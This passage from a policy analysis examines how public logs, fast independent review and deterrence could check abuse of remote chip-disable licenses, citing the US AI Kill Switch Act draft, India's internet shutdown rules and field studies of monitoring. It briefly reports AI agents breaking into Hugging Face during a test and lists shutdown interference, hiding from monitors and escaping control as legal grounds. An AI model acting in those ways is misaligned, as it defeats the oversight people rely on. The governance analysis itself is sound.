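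Chip owners making the second check would have to collect this kind of evidence by measuring repeatedly in several places. The pattern is suspicious because the cutoff is exactly 100 miles an hour and seems to follow the front line, which would be odd for a random fault, though a mistaken setting could produce both. But nobody can tell from measurements who chose the setting. In late November, Zelensky was still saying that the limits were in force, and the public did not yet know who had ordered the first ones.

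### The Newag trains

In 2022, an independent Polish workshop called SPS serviced several trains for the regional operator Lower Silesian Railways. Newag had built the trains but lost the maintenance contract. SPS reassembled them according to the manual, but they would not move. It hired members of Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers, who copied and reverse-engineered the software on the trains' computers. They said they found hidden conditions that locked a train, for instance if it had stood still for ten days or its GPS placed it inside a competitor's workshop. They also found an undocumented sequence of button presses in the driver's cab that unlocked it.

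The operator knew at once that its trains had stopped, and the researchers found the cause within a few months. The public learned of it only in December 2023, more than a year after the first trains were running again. Newag denies installing the locks and has suggested that someone else altered the software. It has sued both the workshop and the researchers, who say they found similar code on other operators' trains.

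A log of commands to those trains would have been empty, because the conditions were already in their software. A log of firmware could have helped with the dispute over who wrote the conditions, since anyone could have compared the software on a locked train with the version Newag had published. The firmware log would not have made the hidden conditions easier to spot in machine code.

The researchers could also open the trains' computers and read what was inside. Petrie and colleagues' sealed case would make it harder for a chip owner to do the same. An owner might need a legal right to have an outside laboratory examine a chip that had stopped for no visible reason.

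### Faults that look like attacks

On July 24, 2025, the day before Reuters published its account of the 2022 cutoff, Starlink went down worldwide for several hours. A Ukrainian commander wrote that it was down along the whole front. SpaceX blamed an internal software problem, so a soldier who assumed that someone had ordered the outage would probably have been wrong.

Chip owners would face false alarms every day. Suppose software compares the measured speed of each of a million chips with its licensed speed every hour, and ordinary faults cause an unexplained mismatch once in 100,000 comparisons. That makes 24 million comparisons and 240 false alarms a day. An owner with 100,000 of those chips would get about one false alarm an hour and would soon stop reading the alerts.

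The owner could set the alarm to sound only when many chips slow down in the same hour. A broken power supply can stop a whole rack of chips, so the owner might have to set the threshold at several hundred, even though 20 chips would almost never fail at once if faults struck each chip separately. An issuer that knew the threshold could slow 50 chips at a time without setting off the alarm, and that might be enough to hold back a whole training run.

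An outside inspector could clear up some cases by watching the owner request a fresh license for a stopped chip and load it. If the chip then runs at full speed, the old license was probably the cause, and if it stays slow, the fault is more likely in the hardware or firmware. An issuer that meant no harm would have no reason to refuse the request. A chip could also sign a statement of why it slowed down. This would settle many more cases, but the chip would need the kind of secret key that Petrie left out of his main design.

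### The chance that somebody speaks up

Suppose that each affected owner checks its outage against the log and reports a mismatch with probability 2%, independently of the others. With n victims, the chance that at least one reports it is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

If each victim independently has a 2% chance of exposing a covert action, the chance that at least one of 100 victims exposes it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. On these assumptions, an issuer could probably hide a small covert action but not a large one.

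The first problem is that only a few operators hold AI chips. In the five-operator example, the seizure has only four victims. If each had a 2% chance of finding the mismatch and reporting it, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.98⁴, or less than 8%. Operators that size would probably check much more often. If each had a 50% chance, the chance of at least one report would be about 94%.

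Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Owners may all buy the same monitoring software and share its blind spots. They may all receive the same plausible letter from the agency, or the same quiet warning not to talk. Each may assume another victim will complain first. Many people could have searched the logs for 1.1.1.1 during those 18 months, but that didn't guarantee early discovery.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that some shared cause silences everyone and that otherwise each owner reports with probability 4%. The average for each owner is still 2%. But with 100 victims the chance of exposure is now

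0.5 × (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰) ≈ 49%

and a thousand victims would raise it only to 50%. Once a few dozen owners are checking, adding more of the same kind hardly helps. It would help more to have someone that the agency cannot silence, such as a foreign customer with its own measurements, or software that files every outage report automatically before any official has had time to call.

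## Reviewing an action after the fact

Suppose operator C finds the order against it in the log, shows that the stated reason is false and tells a newspaper, but its chips still run at half speed. The agency might back down out of embarrassment, or it might insist the order was lawful and leave it in place. Somebody with authority over the agency has to settle the dispute soon enough for a ruling to make a difference.

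### What an entry cannot show

The log entry for the command that slowed C's chips has a valid signature, a statute, an order number and a reason code. A monitor could check all of this and still not know whether the order was lawful. Laws that grant emergency powers often require the action to be necessary and proportionate. Whether a 50% cut met that condition depends on what the agency knew about C, which milder steps it considered and whether it gave C a chance to answer.

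An entry also doesn't show motive. C's compliance report may really have been two days late, but if the agency acted only because an aide to the head of government had phoned, the entry would look the same as if the lateness had been the reason. Any evidence of the call would be in the agency's files.

The reviewer needs those files as they stood when the agency acted, because officials can write a better justification afterwards. The agency could put a hash of its written reasons in the log entry. If it later gave the reviewer a different document, the hashes would not match.

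### What a review needs

The issuer must not be able to appoint, instruct or dismiss the reviewer. In the five-operator example, the group behind the seizure controls the agency through the head of government, so an inspector from the same ministry would be useless. A court is the obvious choice for a national issuer. An international agency would need something like a standing panel with members from several states.

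The review needs a deadline because an operator cannot recover lost computing time. The rules also need to specify whether the order stands or lapses if the reviewer misses the deadline, because that determines which side gains from delay.

The reviewer must be able to get the chips running again. A court could order the agency to sign new licenses, but the agency might stall. The reviewer could instead hold its own signing key. Chips would accept this key only to renew their last license on the same terms for up to 30 days, and only with proof of publication. Someone who stole the key could keep smuggled chips running but could not stop anyone's chips.

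Officials who give unlawful orders must also face a penalty. If a court only cancels the order, the officials lose nothing by trying, and the favored operator keeps whatever it trained in the meantime. A law could provide for dismissing or prosecuting the officials and make the favored operator give up as much computing time as its rivals lost.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, contains some of these parts. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The clauses described here come from the draft that Lieu's office posted, dated ten days earlier.

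The bill covers AI models and the companies that offer them, not chips. It applies to any company that sells access to a system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. Such a company would have to keep the ability to cut off users or shut its system down. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the government would get no access to the company's servers and no universal switch. Company staff would have to carry out every order, whereas a chip stops automatically when its license runs out. After a shutdown, the company could still use its chips for other work.

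The secretary of homeland security could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. An incident is covered if an AI system interfered with a lawful shutdown, hid something from its monitors, escaped its developer's control, or unintentionally caused at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Ted Lieu's office says the power is meant for systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but only the last ground requires any harm. Loss of control includes pursuing a goal that the developer did not intend, which an official could claim about many faulty programs. The order must be proportionate to the incident, but the bill does not require it to be in writing, give reasons or have an end date.

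The Hugging Face break-in shows that the ground stated for an order may not be enough to review it. The bill excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. OpenAI's agents, running on an unreleased model, began the break-in during an internal test, so Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would cover it. If the secretary had issued an order and logged the ground as "loss of control", a reviewer would have needed the test records to judge whether the order was lawful.

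The company must, as far as practicable, tell every operator and user of the system about the order and how it might affect them. For a popular model, this would be close to publication, since millions of people would receive the notice and the bill doesn't forbid them or the company to repeat it. But the notice doesn't have to include the government's reasons, and there would be no searchable central list of orders.

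Once the company confirms that it has complied, the secretary must verify this, for example by inspecting its premises. This audit covers the company's conduct, not whether the order was justified. The secretary must also send Congress a report that covers the determination, each action ordered and the company affected. The bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require anyone to publish it.

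The company has 48 hours to petition the secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force in the meantime, with good reason, because otherwise a company could keep a dangerous model running just by filing a form. The weakness is that the secretary would be reviewing their own order. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the bill treats the petition as refused, so an official could keep a company offline by not replying.

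The company has 60 days from the date of the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review it. This is the only independent review in the bill. The bill doesn't give the court a deadline or say whether the court may suspend the order during the case, though federal courts usually can. Only the company may sue under this clause, so a hospital that depended on the model would have to find another legal route.

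A company that defies an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. That is almost 15 times the daily revenue of a company at the bill's revenue threshold, which earns about $1.4 million a day from its system. Almost any company would therefore obey an order before contesting it. The company is entitled to a hearing before the fine but not before the shutdown. An official who issues an unlawful order faces no penalty.

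Under the bill, federal and state freedom of information laws do not apply to nonpublic information that companies submit. This exemption would cover incident reports, confirmations that an order was carried out and probably the company's petition. The government produces the order and the secretary's written refusal, so the exemption would not cover them and a journalist could request them. Officials might still withhold parts as classified or cut passages that draw on company submissions.

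### Turning the orders into a public record

With a few additions, the bill could produce a usable record of orders.

| As drafted | Addition |
|---|---|
| Company notifies its users | The department also publishes the order in a log within 24 hours, with the company, action, ground and approving official |
| No end date | The order lapses after 14 days unless the department logs a new one |
| Report to Congress with no deadline | Report due within 7 days, with a public version |
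| Silence counts as refusal | The log records the petition and the refusal, including a refusal by silence |
| Company confirms compliance privately | Company logs its own confirmation, so that anyone can compare it with the order |
| Only formal orders count | Company must log any official request to limit a model, even if it agrees voluntarily |

The duty to publish would also have to cover orders issued under other laws. According to Lieu's office, the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two of Anthropic's models because of their hacking abilities. If the public log covered only orders issued under the new power, an official who wanted to avoid publicity could use the export law again.

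Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the measure was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" or to cause unforeseen problems (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). He gave the example of companies that meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. The broad grounds for using the power and the weak review of its use would also make it easier for officials to target a favored company's rivals, though he did not discuss that.

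On November 26, 2026, Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on January 3. If Congress does not, he will have to reintroduce it, though by then he will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House.

### India's internet shutdown orders

India has tried combining publication and review for several years, with a different kind of remote shutdown. Its officials order telecom companies to cut off the internet in a district, often because of protests and sometimes to stop cheating in school exams. The analogy to chips is imperfect, since everyone in the district notices an internet shutdown and the telecom companies carry it out. But the orders serve a similar purpose to the entries in a chip log, and India's experience shows what officials do when the law requires them to publish.

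In August 2019, the Indian government cut off 4G mobile internet in Jammu and Kashmir. In January 2020, the Supreme Court ruled in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* that officials could suspend the internet only if doing so was "necessary" and "unavoidable", and that they had to publish their orders so that people could make other arrangements and challenge the orders. *Curtains over Connectivity* (Maheshwari and Daka, 2024) notes that neither the statute nor the rules then in force required publication. According to Human Rights Watch's *India: Internet Shutdowns Hurt Vulnerable Communities*, 4G did not return to the region until February 2021, 550 days after the cutoff and 13 months after the ruling.

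India's *Telecommunications (Temporary Suspension of Services) Rules, 2024* require the government to publish its suspension orders. An order must give its reasons, define the area it covers and last no more than 15 days. Normally only the top civil servant in the national or state home ministry can issue one. In urgent cases a senior deputy can, but the order lapses unless the top official confirms it within 24 hours. Under the American bill, by contrast, an order stays in force if the secretary does nothing.

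A review committee must receive a copy of the order within 24 hours, meet within five days and record whether the order is lawful, and it can set the order aside. But its three members are senior civil servants of the same government that gave the order. At the national level, they are the cabinet secretary and the heads of the legal and telecom departments. State committees must exclude the home secretary, which makes them slightly more independent.

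### How often officials complied

Human Rights Watch and the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian advocacy group, counted 127 internet shutdowns in 18 of India's 28 states in the three years after the Supreme Court ruled in favor of publishing shutdown orders. Maheshwari and Daka, citing a parliamentary committee's report, say that 11 of the 18 did not publish their orders. They also give a total of 428 shutdowns between 2020 and 2024. The two totals cover different periods but are still hard to reconcile, and Human Rights Watch found no official data that could settle how many shutdowns there had been.

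People who requested shutdown orders often did not receive them. Officials have up to 30 days to answer an information request, and most shutdowns are over by then. They can also refuse if disclosure would harm India's sovereignty or integrity. In *RTI responses from Andhra Pradesh and Gujarat show compliance failure*, the Internet Freedom Foundation reported that Gujarat's home department declined to answer in October 2020, claiming an exemption meant for intelligence and security bodies.

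The 2024 rules did not solve the problem. *Assessing Legality of Internet Shutdown Orders in India under the Telecom Act*, by the Indian legal services organization SFLC.in, examines orders from 2025 and 2026. Officials in Uttar Pradesh, Manipur and Assam cited the superseded rules, and a police superintendent in Bihar cited no law. Some orders in Assam ran "until further orders" despite the 15-day limit. SFLC.in found that officials had sent most orders only to government departments and telecom companies, and that the rules provide no central repository and no real penalty for failing to publish.

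Where orders did become public, the reasons were often boilerplate. The Internet Society, a nonprofit that tracks shutdowns, found that two orders in the state of Manipur, issued 15 days apart in November 2023, gave the same generic justification about "anti-social elements" on social media. A chip agency using a fixed list of reason codes could be just as repetitive, but the codes would make it easy to count how often the agency used each one, and against whom.

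India's publication of shutdown orders shows signs of improving. SFLC.in's tracker, *India Shutdowns* on InternetShutdowns.in, lists ten shutdowns from July 20 to November 2, 2026, nine of them with an order attached. The list does not show how soon each order came out, and it can include only shutdowns SFLC.in has heard about.

### Delhi, July 2026

Even when the government published its orders, review could come too late. In July 2026, it suspended mobile internet within 1.5 kilometers of Jantar Mantar, a protest site in central Delhi, where demonstrators were demanding the education minister's resignation. Internet Society's *Internet suspended in New Delhi, NCT, India* (2026) found no public order for a reported 12-hour shutdown that began on July 22. When SFLC.in went to court later that week, the orders it challenged included one dated July 22.

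The next day's order ran from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. Internet Society (2026) reported that the government extended it four times, to the end of July 25. The committee's five-day deadline falls long after a six-and-a-half-hour order has expired. The 15-day limit had no effect either, because it applies to each order separately. A chip log should therefore count the total time an operator has spent under throttling orders, so that an agency cannot escape a limit by issuing consecutive short orders.

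SFLC.in asked the Delhi High Court to cancel six orders. Free Press Journal's *PIL In Delhi High Court Challenges Internet Shutdown Around Jantar Mantar* reports that the petition accused the ministry of repeating the words "public emergency" and "public safety" without supporting facts. The petition also alleged that an under-secretary, a much more junior official than the rules allow, had issued the orders. The Internet Society, however, attributed the extensions to the home secretary. The under-secretary may only have signed for a superior, but the published orders did not settle this. SFLC.in asked for the internal notes, the intelligence and the committee's records, which could have settled it.

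The court never examined whether any of the orders was lawful. It could not list the case at first because of formatting errors in the filing. The minister resigned on Saturday, July 25, the protest ended, and the internet came back. On Monday, SFLC.in withdrew the petition, according to ETV Bharat's *Plea Against Internet Shutdown Around Jantar Mantar Withdrawn From Delhi HC* (2026).

In 2022, review worked better in West Bengal, where the state had shut down internet access to prevent cheating in school examinations. Maheshwari and Daka recount that the state published the order and the committee's findings only after somebody sued. The High Court then suspended the shutdown as disproportionate. It could do so because it was independent of the state government, could see the state's reasons and acted while the shutdown was still in force.

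A chip that executed only logged commands would fix one of India's problems, because an order that an agency failed to publish would have no effect. It would not improve the agency's reasons or make its reviewers more independent.

### From hour 0 to day 60

Suppose Congress applied the Kill Switch Act's procedure to chips, and the agency in the five-operator example stopped two operators and halved the speed of two more at hour 0. The four rivals would lose 300,000 chip-days every day, 200,000 from the stopped chips and 100,000 from the slowed ones. The favored operator's 100,000 chips would do about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations a day, under the assumptions of the grace-period example. The table includes India's deadlines for comparison.

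| Time | Step | Chip-days the rivals have lost | Operations the favored operator has done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Orders take effect | 0 | 0 |
| Hour 24 | India: committee must have a copy, and an unconfirmed urgent order lapses | 300,000 | 2.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Hour 48 | US bill: last chance to petition the secretary | 600,000 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Day 5 | India: committee must have met | 1.5 million | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
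| Day 7 | US bill: silence becomes a refusal, if the company petitioned at hour 48 | 2.1 million | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Day 15 | India: order expires unless officials issue another | 4.5 million | 4.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Day 30 | India: answer due to an information request filed at hour 0 | 9 million | 8.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Day 35 | None | 10.5 million | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Day 60 | US bill: last day to go to the D.C. Circuit | 18 million | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |

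By day 35, the favored operator could have finished a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size that *Technical Options* gives as an example cap. The deadline for suing would still be 25 days away. The table has no row for the report to Congress because that report has no due date.

Only the two slowed operators received an order they could challenge. A rival with good lawyers would sue on the first day, and a court might suspend the order within the week. The agency stopped the other two operators by letting their licenses lapse, so under the bill's wording they would have nothing to petition against and no date from which to count. A chip law could give them something to appeal by treating any logged license request that the issuer had not answered within 24 hours as a refusal.

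### A faster review

The rules could require the agency to send its full reasons to an independent three-member panel within 24 hours. A throttling order would lapse after 72 hours unless two panel members found enough evidence to keep it in force, and the panel would give a full ruling by day 14. For an unanswered request, the 72 hours would start once the silence counted as a refusal, and the panel could then use its own key to renew the old license.

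If the panel rejected all four actions, the two slowed operators would run at half speed for three days and the two stopped operators would lose four full days. Together they would lose 1.1 million chip-days instead of 18 million. The favored operator would have done about a tenth of a 10²⁶ run.

The chips could enforce the 72-hour limit themselves by returning to full speed unless the log contained the panel's confirmation. They would have to read a current copy of the log first, because otherwise a hostile owner could disconnect them and wait three days. The stopped chips would still depend on the panel, since they would need a new license to start.

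This would make an honest agency's work harder. If it had stopped an operator that was training a model to help make biological weapons, it would have only three days to convince two panel members from outside the agency, perhaps with evidence gathered overnight. Somebody could also free the operator's chips by keeping the panel offline until the order lapsed. To guard against this, the panel would need substitutes on call in several places, with their own copies of the signing equipment.

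## Judging whether exposure would deter a seizure

A group planning a covert seizure would know about the log and the review panel. If it expected a monitor to spot the orders and the panel to free the rivals' chips within days, it might drop the plan. But it might instead expect that nobody would have the power to punish it by the time anyone complained.

### A crime that removes its judges

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) treats offenders as people who weigh the gain from a crime against the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. On this view, a fraud that earns $500 is unprofitable if it carries a 10% chance of a fine above $5,000. A small chance of a large fine deters as well as a large chance of a small one, and it costs the state less because it takes fewer investigators.

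This calculation doesn't work for a seizure. A thief who gets away with the money can still go to prison next year, but a group that takes control of a government can dismiss the prosecutors. The group faces the penalty only if it fails, so an attempt pays if

P·G > (1 − P)·c·F

Here P is the group's chance of success, G is what success is worth to it, c is the chance that somebody catches and punishes it after a failure, and F is the penalty, measured on the same scale as G. The break-even chance of success is therefore

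P = cF / (G + cF)

If a group wants success exactly as much as it fears the penalty (G = F), and one failed attempt in five is punished, its break-even chance of success is 0.2 / 1.2, or about 17%. If the log made punishment for failure certain, the break-even chance would be 50%. A group that put its chances at 30% would go ahead without the log but not with it, while one that put them at 60% would go ahead either way.

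A log raises the chance of catching the group, but c also depends on whether a court punishes its members. If the log exposed every failed attempt and courts convicted half the culprits, c would be 0.5 and the break-even point 33%. The penalty matters too, and under the American kill switch bill an official who gives an unlawful order faces none, so even a perfect record of the order would cause that official little more than embarrassment.

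The table gives the break-even chance of success for different penalties.

| Penalty compared with gain | c = 0.2 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| Equal | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| Ten times | 67% | 83% | 91% |

A head of government who expects to go to prison after losing the next election has little more to lose by attempting a seizure. If the extra penalty for failing is a tenth as large as the gain from succeeding, even certain punishment would stop him only if he put his chances below 9%. The agency official who signs the order might gain a promotion but risks a long prison sentence. If the penalty for failing is ten times the gain and punishment is certain, that official should refuse unless success is at least 91% likely.

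A log that names the approving official probably deters that official more than the leader. The leader could respond by appointing loyalists who share in the gain, or by promising pardons. The promise of a pardon might be credible even if the attempt failed, because a head of government can remain in office after a failed plot.

Whether exposure deters a group depends on the group's own estimate of P. Plotters who talk only to one another may overestimate their chances, and a log would not correct that.

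### Adversaries who fear exposure

Cryptographers have a model of the kind of cheater a log would deter. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell consider people who distrust one another but want to compute a joint result from their private data. Researchers had usually assumed that a dishonest participant either follows the rules while trying to learn extra information or will do anything. Defending against the second kind takes a lot of computation. Aumann and Lindell added a covert adversary, who will break any rule but does not want to get caught.

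These methods guarantee that honest participants will catch a cheater with at least a certain probability, but they do not prevent every attempt to cheat. For example, one participant might prepare ten encrypted copies of a calculation, and the other might open nine of them at random. Someone who tampered with one copy would escape only if it was the unopened one, so the chance of getting caught is 90%. Whether that chance deters a cheater depends on how much they mind being caught.

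Cryptographers later added a requirement that honest participants be able to prove the cheating to outsiders. A chip log meets this requirement for anything the issuer signs.

A group planning a seizure fits this model at first, when its rivals could still stop it. But Aumann and Lindell's adversary minds getting caught at any stage, whereas the group fears exposure less as it gains power. Once it has trained the AI model it wanted, or taken over the courts, it may be happy for everyone to know.

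### Exposing an attempt in time

If the group's chance of success is above the break-even point even when punishment is certain, a log can deter the group only by lowering that chance. That requires someone to expose the attempt early enough for others to stop it.

Let P₀ be the chance of success if nobody noticed, s the chance that somebody exposes the attempt in time, and h the chance that an exposed attempt fails because of the exposure. Then

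P = P₀ × (1 − s × h)

Suppose P₀ is 90%, the gain equals the penalty and punishment after a failure is certain. To bring P below 50%, s × h has to exceed 44%. If the four rival operators check independently, s could be the 94% estimated earlier, and a little under half of exposed attempts would have to fail. If some shared cause silenced all four half the time, s would drop to 47%, and about 95% of exposed attempts would have to fail.

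To deter a seizure, exposure must also come before the group has secured its gain. In the five-operator example, the favored operator could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations by day 35. A newspaper story on day 40 might help convict the group if it later lost power, but it would not undo the run. If the group is confident of keeping power, a panel that can restore licenses within 72 hours is a better deterrent than a longer prison sentence.

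Severe penalties can even make things worse once the log has exposed an attempt. If the group will receive the full penalty whether it stops or carries on and fails, it should carry on, since it can only gain. Suppose that the law cut the penalty to a fifth for anyone who stopped and restored the licenses. With G = F and certain punishment, carrying on would then pay only if

P·F − (1 − P)·F > −F/5

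which means that P must be above 40%. Such a discount has a cost, because a group might try its luck knowing that it could back out cheaply if somebody noticed. Lawmakers could limit the discount to the officials who carry out the orders and offer nothing to the people who planned them.

### Opponents who need to know about one another

Exposure may lower P by letting the group's opponents act together. Political scientist Barry Weingast set out the general argument in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997). A ruler needs the support of some groups of citizens but not all of them, so he can take from one group and share the proceeds with another. The victims cannot stop him on their own. He holds back only if citizens agree on which acts are unacceptable and expect one another to resist them. Weingast argues that a constitution can help citizens reach that agreement.

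The seizure in the five-operator example divides its victims in the same way. Suppose an operator values full capacity at 10, half speed at 5 and a shutdown at 0. If at least three of the four victims resist together, by suing and refusing to work with the agency, the agency backs down and everyone returns to full capacity. If fewer than three resist, the agency stops all their chips. The two stopped operators have nothing to lose, so they will resist. Operator C, at half speed, still has 5 to lose and will resist only if it thinks the chance that enough others will join is above 50%.

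Without a log, C may not know that anyone else has lost capacity, so it has good reason to keep quiet. With a log, C can see from the percentages that two competitors have fallen to zero. It can expect both to resist, and it would be the third. C also knows that the other slowed operator can see the same percentages and make the same calculation. If C had learned this from a private tip, it would not know who else had been told.

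Real companies would be less predictable. One of the stopped operators might prefer to stay silent in exchange for the agency restoring its chips. The log would help the others only if it also showed that restoration, as a sudden return to 100%.

Publicity can also help the people seizing power. In *Seizing Power* (2014), political scientist Naunihal Singh describes military coups as a problem of coordination within the army. Most officers want to avoid fighting other soldiers and to end up on the winning side, so they do what they expect everyone else to do. Plotters therefore try to take over the radio station and announce that they have already won. If enough officers believe the announcement, they go along with the coup and it succeeds.

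A head of government could use a chip log to publicize a seizure. He could declare an emergency, log every order with a statute and a reason, and use the published percentages to show the country that his favored operator now has half the running chips. Exposure would not deter him, because he had chosen it. In the formula, he accepts a c of 1 and needs only a P above the break-even point. The log might even raise P by persuading undecided people that he has already won.

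A log would make it harder for someone attempting a seizure to bluff about his support. He could falsely claim in a broadcast that others back him, but anyone deciding whether to cooperate could check the log to see whether the second approver has signed the order and the panel has confirmed it. If all the signatures are genuine, though, the log would confirm how strong he is.

Chips also remove an obstacle that coup plotters face. A coup fails if enough soldiers refuse to move, but a chip runs any command with a valid signature. The people who still have to coordinate are the victims and those who might help them, such as judges, legislators and foreign governments.

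Publicity alone may not stop a determined official, since the Delhi internet shutdown and, by Ukraine's account, the Starshield speed limits continued after they became public. An official can withstand exposure more easily if it is still possible to dispute who was responsible.

### What a warning changes

Nobody has tested a public log on people trying to seize power. Studies of whether people cheat less when they learn somebody is watching have mostly involved offenders who had less to gain.

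The closest test to a political seizure took place during Afghanistan's parliamentary election in September 2010. Officials posted the vote count outside each polling center and sent a copy to a provincial office, which added up the counts. In *Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud*, Callen and Long (2015) compared photographs of the posted counts with the official results from about a month later. The numbers should have been identical, but they differed at almost four-fifths of the polling stations that had both.

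Callen and Long also ran an experiment at 471 polling centers in 19 provincial capitals. On election day, their staff delivered letters to the managers of 238 randomly chosen centers, explaining that researchers would photograph the forms the next day to look for changes. Candidates' agents stole or damaged forms at 18.9% of the centers without a letter and 8.1% of the centers with one. The best-connected candidate in each province received about a quarter fewer votes at the polling stations whose managers had been warned.

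The more direct measure of fraud gave a weaker result. Many forms were missing, so the researchers could photograph only about 20% at the warned centers and 15% at the others. They estimated that the letters prevented between 9 and 17 altered votes per polling station for each candidate with a connection in the provincial office, but the margin of error includes no effect. The staff had to rely on local residents' accounts of the thefts.

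The letters went to local managers, but votes fell for powerful candidates. Callen and Long suggest that a manager who knew somebody would document a missing form might stand up to a candidate's agent. This supports the idea that a log works through the officials who must carry out an order. The experiment also shows that a warning can matter where courts are weak. Callen and Long knew of no candidate who received a criminal penalty, though an independent commission threw out about a quarter of the ballots and 30 seats changed hands.

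The main reason to be careful with the comparison is that that commission still existed after the election, whereas plotters at a chip agency might expect to abolish the equivalent body. The candidates also needed many small frauds in many places, and each manager had a chance to refuse. A chip agency could stop 200,000 chips if a few people cooperated.

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports a much larger effect. Between January and July 2018, the monitoring system at a large American academic medical center flagged 444 employees who had opened patients' records without permission. The center emailed 219 of them that night to say that it had noticed and that they had violated a patient's privacy. The other 225 received no warning. Four of the warned employees (2%) opened records without permission again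 during the study, compared with 90 of the others (40%).

The result needs some caution. The journal labels the trial "nonrandomized", although the researchers write that they selected the warned employees at random. The methods section describes a statistical test on hospitals' Medicaid costs, which is unrelated to the study and presumably came from another paper. Culbertson works at Protenus, a company that sells software for detecting this kind of access. Still, if the two groups were otherwise alike, the difference between 2% and 40% is too large for these problems to explain easily.

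The employees had little to gain. Of the 326 repeat violations in the unwarned group, 313 involved the same patient as the first violation, so most of the employees were probably looking up somebody they knew. The center took no disciplinary action until the trial was over, but the employees must have known they could lose their jobs. The penalty was many times the gain, and the email raised their estimate of c. The email would be a good model for stopping an agency employee from delaying a license to settle a grudge. The signing software could warn the employee that the entry, including their name, would be public within a minute.

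The trial provides almost no evidence about how exposure would affect someone who stood to gain control of a country. It does suggest that a log should be brought to people's attention before they sign an order, since the hospital's monitoring system was already running when each of the 444 employees first broke the rule.

### Detection without punishment

A lot of cheating can continue even when detection is certain. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. Auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. Before construction began, randomly chosen villages were told that auditors would definitely check their projects and read out the results at a public meeting.

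To measure theft, engineers dug holes in the finished roads and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel the roads contained. Other staff asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken compared the estimated cost with what each village claimed to have spent. On average, 27.7% of the money was missing in the villages without a guaranteed audit and 19.2% in the villages with one. Olken estimated the reduction at between 5 and 9 percentage points, depending on the calculation. He had built four short test roads to find out how much material disappears during honest construction, but he warns that the absolute levels of missing money are less reliable than the difference between the two groups.

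The chance of an audit rose 25-fold, yet the missing share fell by less than a third, apparently because c rose much less than that. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but most of these problems were missing receipts or skipped procedures, which look suspicious without proving theft. Prosecutions of village officials were rare. Where the village head faced an election within two years, Olken estimated that audits cut the missing share to about 6%.

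A chip log would often produce the same kind of evidence, since an entry can look suspicious but a prosecutor would need the agency's files to prove a plot. The election result is more encouraging for ordinary abuse than for a seizure, since a group that plans to control or cancel the next election doesn't have the same reason to avoid embarrassment as officials who need votes.

*Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* similarly reports that, among 303 surveyed staff at a Taiwanese medical center, intention to follow the rules was stronger in those who thought punishment was certain and in those who thought it was severe. But the survey measured stated intentions, and people may overstate how well they would behave.

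Olken also tested whether villagers could do the auditors' work. In some villages he sent hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. In others he added an anonymous comment form, and staff read out a summary of the replies. Neither measure reduced the missing share by a statistically significant amount. The invitations cut the amount missing from wages, which workers had a personal reason to check, but not from materials, which account for most of the cost.

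The comment forms offer some direct evidence for the coordination argument. Adding them to the invitations did not make villagers more likely to discuss corruption. But serious responses, such as demanding the money back or replacing a supplier, were 70% more common in villages that received the forms than in villages that received neither forms nor invitations. Olken suggests that some villagers already knew about the problem but were unsure whom to support, and that the summary showed them many others agreed. The absolute effect was small, because serious responses occurred at only 3% of meetings.

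Official monitoring may also discourage public monitoring. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista 2020) reanalyzed Olken's experiment and found that the invitations and comment forms did reduce missing spending substantially where there was no guaranteed audit, but that the effect disappeared where there was one. The paper argues that people put less effort into monitoring when they trust an official to do it. Owners and journalists could likewise become less watchful if a chip agency had its own inspectors, which would be dangerous if the group behind a seizure controlled those inspectors.

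### A secret power with a public count

Unlike the villages and the hospital, the FBI has secret powers, and it has used one of them much less since the rules and audits tightened.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The collection also includes messages to and from Americans, and the FBI can search it for a particular American. According to the government's fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, the FBI made 119,383 such searches in 2022, 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024. It made 7,413 in 2025, still 94% fewer than in 2022. The FBI also audits the searches and refers suspected deliberate misconduct to its Inspection Division.

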